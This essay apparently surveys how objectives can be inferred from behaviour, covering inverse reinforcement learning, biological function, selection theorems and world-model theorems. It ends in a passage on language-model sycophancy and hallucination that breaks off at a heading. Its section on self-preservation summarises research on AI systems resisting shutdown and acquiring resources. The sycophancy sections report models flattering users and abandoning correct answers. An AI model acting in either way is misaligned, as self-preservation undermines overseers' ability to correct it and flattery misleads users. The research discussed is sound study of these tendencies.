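The forager made one choice at a time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* handles chains of decisions, where the point of one step may be what it makes possible later. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. The inputs are the possible situations, or states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a record of what the agent did. The output is a reward for each step. The method usually assumes that the agent maximises

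r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It looks for rewards that would make every observed action at least as good as the alternatives.

Many reward functions can make an agent's observed actions optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed actions clearly better than the others, but this rule for choosing among rewards is not evidence about the agent.

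With Daishi Harada, they had already described a more interesting ambiguity in 1999. Take any reward r and give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from s to s′, the new reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Along any path, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounts make the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every path from that state.

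Suppose an animal has to cross a ridge to get from its nest to some food. Reaching the food earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns any, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the nest. If the ridge is then given a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0, the reward for reaching the ridge becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for going on to the food becomes 10 − 10 = 0. The trip is still worth 9, but the new rewards seem to describe an animal that wants to reach the ridge and does not care about food, whereas the original rewards described one that wants food and has to cross the ridge to get it.

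Removing the food does not show which reward is correct. Under the second reward, the animal gets −1 for each turn it waits on the ridge and −10 for going back to the nest. In the long run these penalties cancel the 9 it gained by climbing, so under either reward it has no reason to climb. The two rewards imply the same behaviour in every environment with these states. The ambiguity therefore doesn't matter for predicting what the animal will do, but it means that the rewards can't be read as a list of what the animal wants.

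Other ambiguities do affect predictions. If an animal's choices show that a path leading to berries half the time and nuts half the time is worth 5 to it on average, berries could be worth 10 and nuts 0, or the other way round. In a second forest, where the path leads to berries nine times out of ten, it would be worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of data. Shifting reward between outcomes, as in this example, is among the changes that can make predictions wrong in a new environment.

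#### Observing more than one environment

A second forest would therefore help settle what the animal values. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh considered an experimenter who can change where each action leads and watch the same agent each time. They proved that a small number of such experiments can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, much as ten pairs of patches narrowed w by a factor of about a thousand. The scale of the rewards remains unknown, because doubling them all leaves behaviour unchanged. If the experimenter can use only certain environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

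Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch reached a related result in 2021 for agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one. Mistakes are informative, because an agent makes them less often when more is at stake. In the standard model, an agent that prefers one of two actions 73% of the time values it 1 unit more. Even so, an observer who knew the exact probability π(a|s) of every action a in every state s of one environment could only conclude that

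r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and v can be any set of numbers. This is the shaping formula again, with v in place of −Φ. Cao and colleagues showed that data from two sufficiently different environments, or from the same agent with two different values of γ, determine the reward up to a constant.

This is compatible with the example of the ridge, in which no change of environment could help. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so when an action starts to lead somewhere else, E[v(s′)] changes and a fixed r(s, a) cannot offset the change. In the ridge example, the reward depends on where the animal arrives, so it adjusts automatically. Whether more data can single out an objective therefore depends partly on what form of objective the researcher allows.

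Two environments may also not be "sufficiently different". If an animal could choose between (4, 1) and (2, 3) in one forest and between (5, 1) and (2, 4) in another, we would still know nothing about w. An experimenter can rearrange a maze but not the conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived. These methods are better for finding out what an animal pursues now than what selection favoured.

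### One feature, several objectives

A mammal's large canine teeth are good at giving an injurious bite whether they evolved for hunting or for defence, so testing how well they do this would not show which purpose they evolved for. In a similar example from Losos, hawks and shrikes use a hooked beak to seize prey, while the Australian shrike-tit uses one to tear bark from trees as it looks for insects.

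Other facts about the animal can often decide such cases. Male musk deer have long canines that stick out below the lip, while females have much shorter ones, and both sexes eat plants. Fighting between males explains this pattern, and hunting does not.

The frog's eye is a harder case. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 that some cells in a frog's retina respond to small, dark, moving objects. These cells help the frog catch flies, but it will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. It is hard to tell whether evolution selected the detector for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving objects, because the two mostly coincided in the ponds where frogs evolved.

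Philosophers care about this because many of them hope to explain what a brain signal means in terms of what it was selected to do. Fodor argued that such an explanation cannot work, using frogs as his example. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark things do equally well wherever all the small dark things are flies, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other.

Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal from the frog's detector. The frog's tongue and stomach do their jobs only if there is food where the signal indicates, so in her view the signal means something like "frog food", and it is false if the frog swallows a pellet. Karen Neander looks at the detector itself. It succeeded in the past by responding to small, dark, moving things, and it is working perfectly when it responds to a pellet. A detector that ignored such things would be damaged.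 She therefore thinks its job is to detect them, and that doing so also helps the frog feed.

Dennett doubts that there is always a fact about what a system was selected to optimise. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he imagines a zoo where frogs live entirely on pellets that the keepers toss past them. After some generations, the frogs' fly detector has been keeping them alive by finding pellets, but its function did not switch from flies to pellets at any particular moment.

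Much of the disagreement goes away when the aim is to infer an objective. Both answers appear in Neander's chain, in which the detector responded to small dark things, by doing so found flies, and so fed the frog. Food improved the frog's chances of reproducing, so a small dark catch that was inedible would not have helped it. Fodor is right that we could not learn this from frogs' ordinary behaviour in the pond. But if half of the small dark things in a pond were poisonous, selection for getting food should favour frogs that could tell the difference, whereas selection for catching small dark things as such would not.

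The description in terms of small dark things is better for predicting what today's frog will do in a room full of pellets.

### The brain's loss functions

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. One proposal is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions by combining networks trained on candidate tasks, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons across the evolutionary tree. The hope is to better specify what AI systems should do. Mineault and colleagues describe many of their survey's proposals as embryonic.

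The methods are worth combining because each can supply something the others lack. Comparisons between species might show which drives are old and widely shared. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate from behaviour how strong a drive is, and researchers can train networks to test whether the drive would produce the right kind of neurons.

An objective is hard to separate from everything else that shapes a brain. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes the most ambitious version of the problem, which is to find the set of objectives, constraints and learning rules that would together produce every measured feature of a circuit, and acknowledges that this is difficult. The bacterium gives an idea of how difficult it may be. The researchers knew its reactions and had measured the oxygen limit, but two different objectives could still account for the acetate. Nobody has a comparable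 list of the limits on a human brain.

One can also apply inverse reinforcement learning inside the brain. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* treats a network's neurons as agents that choose at each moment whether to fire, and infers a reward for each state of the network from how they respond. For instance, if the network's function were to represent an input x, the reward could be −(x − x̂)², where x̂ is the best estimate of x from the network's activity. The method has the same ambiguities as other inverse reinforcement learning, and someone still has to interpret the reward it returns.

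Most of the progress has been with animal behaviour. In 2018 Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues recovered what the worm *C. elegans* seeks on a surface that is warmer at one end. Well-fed worms headed for the temperature they had grown up at, and starved worms avoided it. Comparing the two groups shows that the worms value that temperature because of its link with food, which makes the comparison a little like using a second environment.

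Zoe Ashwood and colleagues found in 2022 that they could describe the behaviour of mice in a maze better by letting the animals' goals change over time. Jingyang Ke and colleagues extended this in 2025 with SWIRL, which models an animal as switching between several reward functions, each of which can depend on what the animal has recently done. SWIRL fitted animal behaviour better than versions without this dependence on recent behaviour.

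This is progress in describing behaviour, but it makes the original proposal look harder. A mouse that wants water until it has drunk and then wants to explore does not have one reward function that a developer could copy into an AI system. A deeper objective, such as keeping the body in a good state, may govern the switching, but published work does not yet seem to have recovered one from a brain in a form that could be used to train a model. Each extra reward function also makes it easier to fit behaviour that is not optimal for anything.

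## Features that many different objectives would favour

Inverse methods work best when different objectives lead to different choices. Many shared features are little help in telling objectives apart because almost any objective would favour them. Good eyesight, for example, helps an animal find food, avoid predators and recognise mates.

Suppose a feature appears with probability 0.95 under objective A, 0.90 under objective B and 0.05 without selection. Finding it in one system favours A over no selection by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, but favours A over B by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Favouring A over B by 19 to 1 would take 55 systems with independent origins, all with the feature. A single system without it favours B over A by 0.10/0.05, or 2 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 13 systems that have it.

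The more objectives favour a feature, the more likely it is to appear whichever of them the system was selected to optimise. Its presence is therefore stronger evidence that selection occurred, but is less useful for identifying the objective.

### Selection theorems

In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed using mathematical proof to find widely favoured features. A *selection theorem* identifies a property that selection would favour across a broad class of environments, whether the selection comes from evolution, training or competition for profit. Wentworth is mainly interested in whether agents have goals and a model of the world, what kind of mathematical object represents each, and how the parts fit together.

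His standard examples are the *coherence theorems*. An agent might pay a coin to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After three trades it has its apple back and three fewer coins. If selection favours agents with more coins, an agent with consistent preferences will outcompete this one.

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's idea, describes a general version that assumes selection favours agents that gain more of some measurable resource. It also assumes that agents distinguish between states of the world, and that their actions are bets that use up resources now and may return some later. Under these assumptions, the most successful agents choose as if they were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes. This does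 little to identify an objective, because an agent saving coins for fruit has the same reason to avoid losing them as an agent saving them for weapons.

Wentworth himself thinks the coherence theorems have serious flaws. They take the resource for granted, but he would like a theorem to derive what counts as one. They also assume that an agent's preferences do not depend on how it reached its present state. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives financial markets as a counterexample. Nobody can extract money from an ideal market through a cycle of trades, so the theorems imply that the market as a whole maximises some utility function, but it need not. Suppose the traders together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. An Apple share will be worth more Google shares if earlier trades enriched the traders who like Apple than if they enriched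 the traders who like Google. The market's preferences therefore depend on its history as well as its holdings.

Wentworth also warns that a theorem built on a poor definition will probably need strong assumptions and prove little. Organisms and trained networks often seem to consist of modules, and he would like to prove when selection produces them, but he considers the usual measures of modularity crude.

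A well-known theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby has a similar weakness. They claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby proved only that the best regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but few people would call it a model of the system.

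Rohin Shah, who summarised Wentworth's proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, had argued earlier that coherence alone does not make an agent pursue goals. If utility can depend on the entire history of events, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. The coherence theorems therefore need a further assumption, for instance that there is a resource the agent does not value for its own sake and has no other reason to give up. An agent that spends coins to swap fruit is not wasting them if it enjoys swapping. Shah thought that suitable assumptions might well hold for AI systems, but he was more excited about studying particular ways in which people might develop advanced AI.

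Another commenter asked why researchers should not model people in whatever way suits the purpose at hand. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the chosen model. For example, if a prediction has two separate peaks, a single best estimate will be misleading. A reviewer who returned to the proposal a couple of years later still valued it, but had seen little research on it since and wondered whether the problem was currently too hard for the field.

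Coherence theorems prove that some other agent would do better than an inconsistent one, but not that evolution or training would find that agent. Using them in the inference therefore requires a reason to think that the selection process got close to the best design.

### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues avoid some of these problems by assuming only that an agent performs well. Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In each state it has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and does not choose at random. A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series.

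The agent has to be good at every goal of up to n steps. More precisely, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and see its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

These estimates are what they mean by a *world model*.

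The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. An observer offers the agent two goals for the next ten presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. The probability of at most two openings is 38%, and the probability of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The observer can infer from the switching point alone that the button opens the door between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

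An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but longer goals reduce the resulting error. For P = 0.5, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps has a maximum error of 0.075. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often has the same maximum error if the goals can have 901 steps. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the first agent's maximum error is nearly five times P, so that agent may know almost nothing about such events.

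The result does not hold if every goal concerns only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer could then learn nothing definite about the transition probabilities, even from an optimal agent.

The method was also tested on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

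*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot fully see the current state. The theorem applies to a random agent only if it does more than half as well as the best agent, because an agent can achieve half by tossing a coin to choose between two opposite goals, and an observer would learn nothing from the toss. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. For example, if a perfect agent would rather aim for three failures in a row than one success, but would rather aim for one success than four failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

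The extension also shows how unusual these goals are. They have no time limit, so even an agent that can see nothing does best by making the right first choice and then moving at random. It may achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Training usually scores networks on data they can observe or on people's ratings, so it is not obvious that the theorem covers these networks.

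#### Why the converse does not follow

The theorem implies that an agent that succeeds at enough goals almost certainly has a world model, but it does not limit how often world models appear in other systems. A weather simulation, for example, contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could also have an accurate world model and still perform badly because it plans poorly. So finding a world model does not show that selection favoured success at many goals. Nor does it show that the agent uses the model, since the proof establishes only that the agent's choices encode it.

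The term "world model" is another source of error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. Richens and colleagues count a record of the current state, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, as a world model only if it can also be used to predict what each action would do. Two networks could therefore both have "world models" without sharing a feature in any useful sense.

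Even a real world model mostly carries information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximise a reward attached to states, in a world with n states and m actions. If an observer starts with every possible world equally likely and then learns which policy is best, the observer gains

n log₂ m

bits of information about the world. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. It is the same for every reward that varies between states, because each of the 4¹⁰ possible policies is the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds. The amount of information in a policy may be a sign of optimisation, but it cannot distinguish between rewards.

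*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a companion to that paper, gives the example of a mouse that chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. If we know that the mouse wants cheese and always finds it, we can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes. But if we don't know what the mouse wants, the cheese could equally be in the blue boxes, with the mouse avoiding it.

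Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents whose decisions do not affect the world, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. They prove that if an agent keeps deciding well after a wide enough range of changes to the world, one can almost always reconstruct from its decisions which variables cause which. Small mistakes by the agent lead to proportionately small errors in the probabilities estimated this way, though weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes, although an agent that has one may still fail to do so.

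An agent can achieve many goals in an unchanging world without a causal model. If smoke and fire always appear together, it can plan without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know once someone brings in a smoke machine, because smoke can then appear without fire. Fewer objectives require a causal model than require a list of transition probabilities, so a causal model is somewhat better evidence about the objective.

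### Self-preservation and resources

The best-known claim about widely favoured features is about advanced AI. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, unless they were designed not to. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it cannot win games while it is off. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 under the name *instrumental convergence*, writing that the same intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals.

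In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among nine others. If the ten states have ten different rewards, the best state is one of the nine in 90% of the ways to assign those rewards. An agent that cares only about its final state will therefore carry on in 90% of them. Turner and colleagues generalised this to any case where the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another. For every reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

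In the same example, we learn little about the reward if the agent carries on, because we can rule out only the 10% of assignments in which shutdown is best. The less common behaviour, shutting down, is much more informative because it rules out the other 90%.

Later work has qualified the result in several ways:

- The theorem counts reward functions, and developers do not choose rewards by lot. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár looked only at goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They still found that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they had to assume that it learned one of those goals more or less at random.
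- The count depends on what rewards can apply to. Turner found that the tendency disappears if a reward can depend on every action and observation along the way, because the agent no longer has more to gain from options that lead to more final states.
- Trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that optimality is not essential. The tendency also appears under many other decision rules, as long as changing the rule's settings can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.
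- The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that the tendencies are narrower than Bostrom's list. With randomly chosen desires, he found a bias towards keeping those desires, towards leaving less to chance and towards having more choices later. He did not find the other items, and thought the biases gave at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic.

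These qualifications mostly concern how likely the behaviour is, and they matter less for inferring objectives. If self-preservation is common across objectives, finding it is weak evidence about which one produced it. It may be informative if it is rare, but one would first have to know which objectives produce it, and one cannot learn that by counting all possible rewards.

### Compression

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that brains and trained networks represent things in similar ways because of a very general pressure. In their view, any system that survives by predicting an uncertain world with limited energy or memory has to compress its experience. When conditions keep changing, the most efficient way to do this is to rely on relations that stay the same.

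The connection between prediction and compression is exact for many networks. If a network assigns probability p to an outcome, the best code for its predictions records that outcome in −log₂ p bits. Training usually reduces the average of this quantity, and therefore the length of the record.

Suppose that a classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them and is always 90% confident. Its loss is 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 bits when it is wrong. If grass misleads it half of the time, its average loss is 1.7 bits per picture, which is worse than the 1 bit it would lose by assigning 50% to everything. A classifier that is equally confident but uses the animal's shape, and is always right, loses only 0.15 bits per picture. If recognising shapes takes an extra 8,500 bits of storage, its lower loss compared with assigning 50% to everything makes up for this after about 10,000 pictures.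 A network could instead memorise a separate rule for every setting, but those rules take up more storage with each new setting. Dittrich and Kinne therefore predict that, once the settings are varied enough, using stable features takes fewer bits in total.

Brains and networks may resemble each other because they see similar pictures, perform similar tasks and sometimes have similar architectures, rather than because of compression. Dittrich and Kinne accept that these factors matter. To separate the explanations, they suggest training networks with the same data and architecture but varying the changes in viewpoint, lighting and so on that the networks experience. If compression is responsible, networks should become more brain-like as those changes get closer to what animals experience, even after accounting for accuracy on the task.

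This experiment would be more decisive than the evidence Dittrich and Kinne review, most of which fits both explanations. For instance, efficient signalling in the fly's eye suggests that energy is scarce, but not that scarcity makes flies and networks represent the world alike. Dittrich and Kinne also acknowledge that they have no formula for converting the brain's energy use into bits.

Two systems could each compress well by relying on different stable relations. Dittrich and Kinne mention marks left by a camera and hidden common causes, both of which can remain predictive across many settings. They attribute differences between brains and networks, such as how few neurons are active at once, to different resource limits. That may be correct, but it means that many differences do not count against the proposal, while similarities count in its favour. They do name some results that would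 count against it, such as finding no relation between efficient compression and good performance under changed conditions.

If the proposal is right, the similarity between brains and networks is weaker evidence that they share an objective, because it would come from limited resources and a shared world. Recognising objects, predicting the next moment and avoiding predators all benefit from efficient prediction. This would fit the finding that networks trained with and without object labels predicted activity in the macaque's visual areas about equally well.

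### Features that few objectives would favour

Identifying an objective requires features that its rivals would not produce. Suppose that 20 objectives are equally plausible, and that a feature always appears under the objectives that favour it. Under the others, it appears only as often as it would if nothing favoured it.

| Kind of feature | Objectives that favour it | Probability if nothing favours it | Ratio for one of the 20 objectives over none | Probability of each favoured objective, if one of the 20 was at work |
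|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and general | 18 | 0.05 | 18 to 1 | 5.5% |
| Cheap and specialised | 1 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 | 51% |
| Costly and specialised | 1 | 0.001 | 51 to 1 | 98% |

The general feature barely changes the probability of any objective from its initial 5%. The specialised feature that uses little energy and poses little danger is better at picking out an objective, but it could easily be an accident. A specialised feature that uses a lot of energy or endangers its owner is much less likely to be an accident, because selection for almost anything else tends to eliminate it.

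The honeybee's sting is a good example of an informative feature. When a worker stings a mammal, the barbs usually hold the sting in the skin, and she dies after tearing herself away. Selection for the worker's own survival would hardly ever produce this, but selection for her relatives' success could, because workers rarely reproduce and the detached sting keeps pumping venom into an animal that threatens the colony. The alignment of grid cells was informative for a similar reason, since it reduces performance on the rival objective.

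A harmful feature can still be a by-product of selection for something else. Sickle-cell disease is often fatal without treatment, yet the mutation that causes it is common in parts of Africa. The mutation spread because people with one copy have some protection against malaria. People with two copies get the disease, which selection did not favour.

Researchers also have to work out how much of a disadvantage a feature would be under each rival objective. Large canine teeth are a disadvantage for a plant-eater that never fights, but not for one whose mating success depends on fighting. A feature may look specialised only because nobody has considered another objective that would also favour it.

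General features can together narrow the list of candidate objectives if different sets of objectives favour them. If half of the objectives favour each of five features, independently of the others, about one objective in 32 will favour all five. If 90% of objectives favour each feature, it would take about 28 independent features to narrow the list to one objective in 20. World models, self-preservation and resource acquisition would narrow it less than this calculation suggests, because long-term goals tend to favour all three.

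Specialised features are harder to study by counting origins, because fewer lineages have been under selection for them. Stings that detach have evolved separately in honeybees, some social wasps and some harvester ants. All of these insects live in colonies, and a few such cases are better evidence about the objective than good eyesight in thousands of species.

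## Traits shared by language models and what trained them in

Researchers have no record of most of the history that shaped dolphins, but developers of language models often keep the training text, the ratings and copies of the model saved during training (*checkpoints*), and sometimes publish them. Researchers can therefore look for the selection pressure directly, and in a few experiments somebody already knows what the model was selected to optimise.

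Training usually has two stages. In *pretraining*, gradient descent adjusts a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They often start with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. *Reinforcement learning* then strengthens the kinds of answer that receive a high reward. To make the reward reflect human judgement, developers often take it from a *preference model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. Each stage has its own objective, so knowing when a trait appeared helps identify which objective produced it.

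### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right one.

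The five assistants came from three companies and had presumably learned from much of the same web text, so their origins were not independent. All five had also been trained with human feedback, which left no assistant without it for comparison. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the feedback.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

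P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. This is much like Lande and Arnold's regression for animals, with raters' choices in place of survival. It correctly predicted 71% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

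A single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by about 6 percentage points at most. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so if GPT-4's labels were accurate, they were selecting for both.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a plain correction for each. They also generated 4,096 sycophantic answers that agreed with each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. The Claude 2 preference model scored these answers higher than the plain corrections 95% of the time. The plain corrections gave no explanation, so the model may have been rewarding detail. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answers,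 but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so an earlier training stage must have contributed.

#### How strongly do people reward agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so a language model judged whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

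| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, shows a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, shows a slight preference against such agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether human feedback teaches flattery depends on who gives the ratings and what they rate.

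A weak average preference can still produce a lot of sycophancy. Suppose a user is mistaken, and 80% of a model's possible answers correct the mistake and earn a reward of 2.5. Another 10% agree clumsily and earn 0, and the last 10% agree persuasively and earn 4. In a comparison between an answer that agrees and one that corrects, each wins half the time, so the gap is zero. But if training favours the best of 16 answers, it will favour persuasive agreement whenever at least one of the 16 agrees persuasively, which happens 81% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. We can't tell from the averages in the table whether they are overrepresented.

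Changing the reward is a more direct test. Developers sometimes have a language model grade answers by written criteria instead of asking people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and compared it with the same model trained on criteria that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement, or sycophancy. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. Rewarding these values can therefore select for agreement, but the effect here was small.

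Something similar happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it had become unreliable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. This comes close to a forward test, because the model became more sycophantic after the reward changed. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought the changes might have acted together.

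#### Two kinds of sycophancy

Researchers have variously traced sycophancy to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that part of the disagreement comes from measuring only how often a model changes its answer. That depends on how firmly the model held the answer as well as on how far the user moved it. They measure the two separately:

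gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion pushes it by at least the size of the original gap. Suppose a base model starts with a gap of 1 and the suggestion pushes it by 1.5, while its post-trained version starts with a gap of 3 and is pushed by 2. Only the base model changes its answer, even though the suggestion pushed the post-trained version further.

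One study compared 13 checkpoints from four base models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Predicting text probably selects for this, because professors in human writing tend to be right about their subjects. But when a user objected without giving a reason or naming an alternative, the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did.

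Two of those checkpoints had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so this behaviour doesn't require a reward for pleasing people, though such a reward may strengthen it. The models may have learned it by imitating examples in which assistants apologised and changed their answers. The finding that base models keep their answers is less certain, since Yao and colleagues cite work in which some smaller base models abandoned theirs about half the time.

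Two assistants can also seem equally sycophantic because of the context given with the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training.

### Confident false answers

Language models also tend to state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements inevitable in a base model, and that tests that reward guessing then keep developers from removing the behaviour.

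The argument about pretraining compares producing statements with judging them. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and use the base model's probabilities to sort them, calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. If δ is close to zero and the model sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly, at least about 20% of what it produces will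 be false.

Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because no pattern predicts them. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text provides an estimate of how many never appear. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Training selects for matching the probabilities of the text, and false statements are a by-product. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss as one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so gradient descent tends to push it towards zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly.

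The proof doesn't depend on a model's architecture, so we would expect base models to hallucinate even if developers built them independently. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, and any errors would make hallucination worse. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

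#### Do tests reward guessing?

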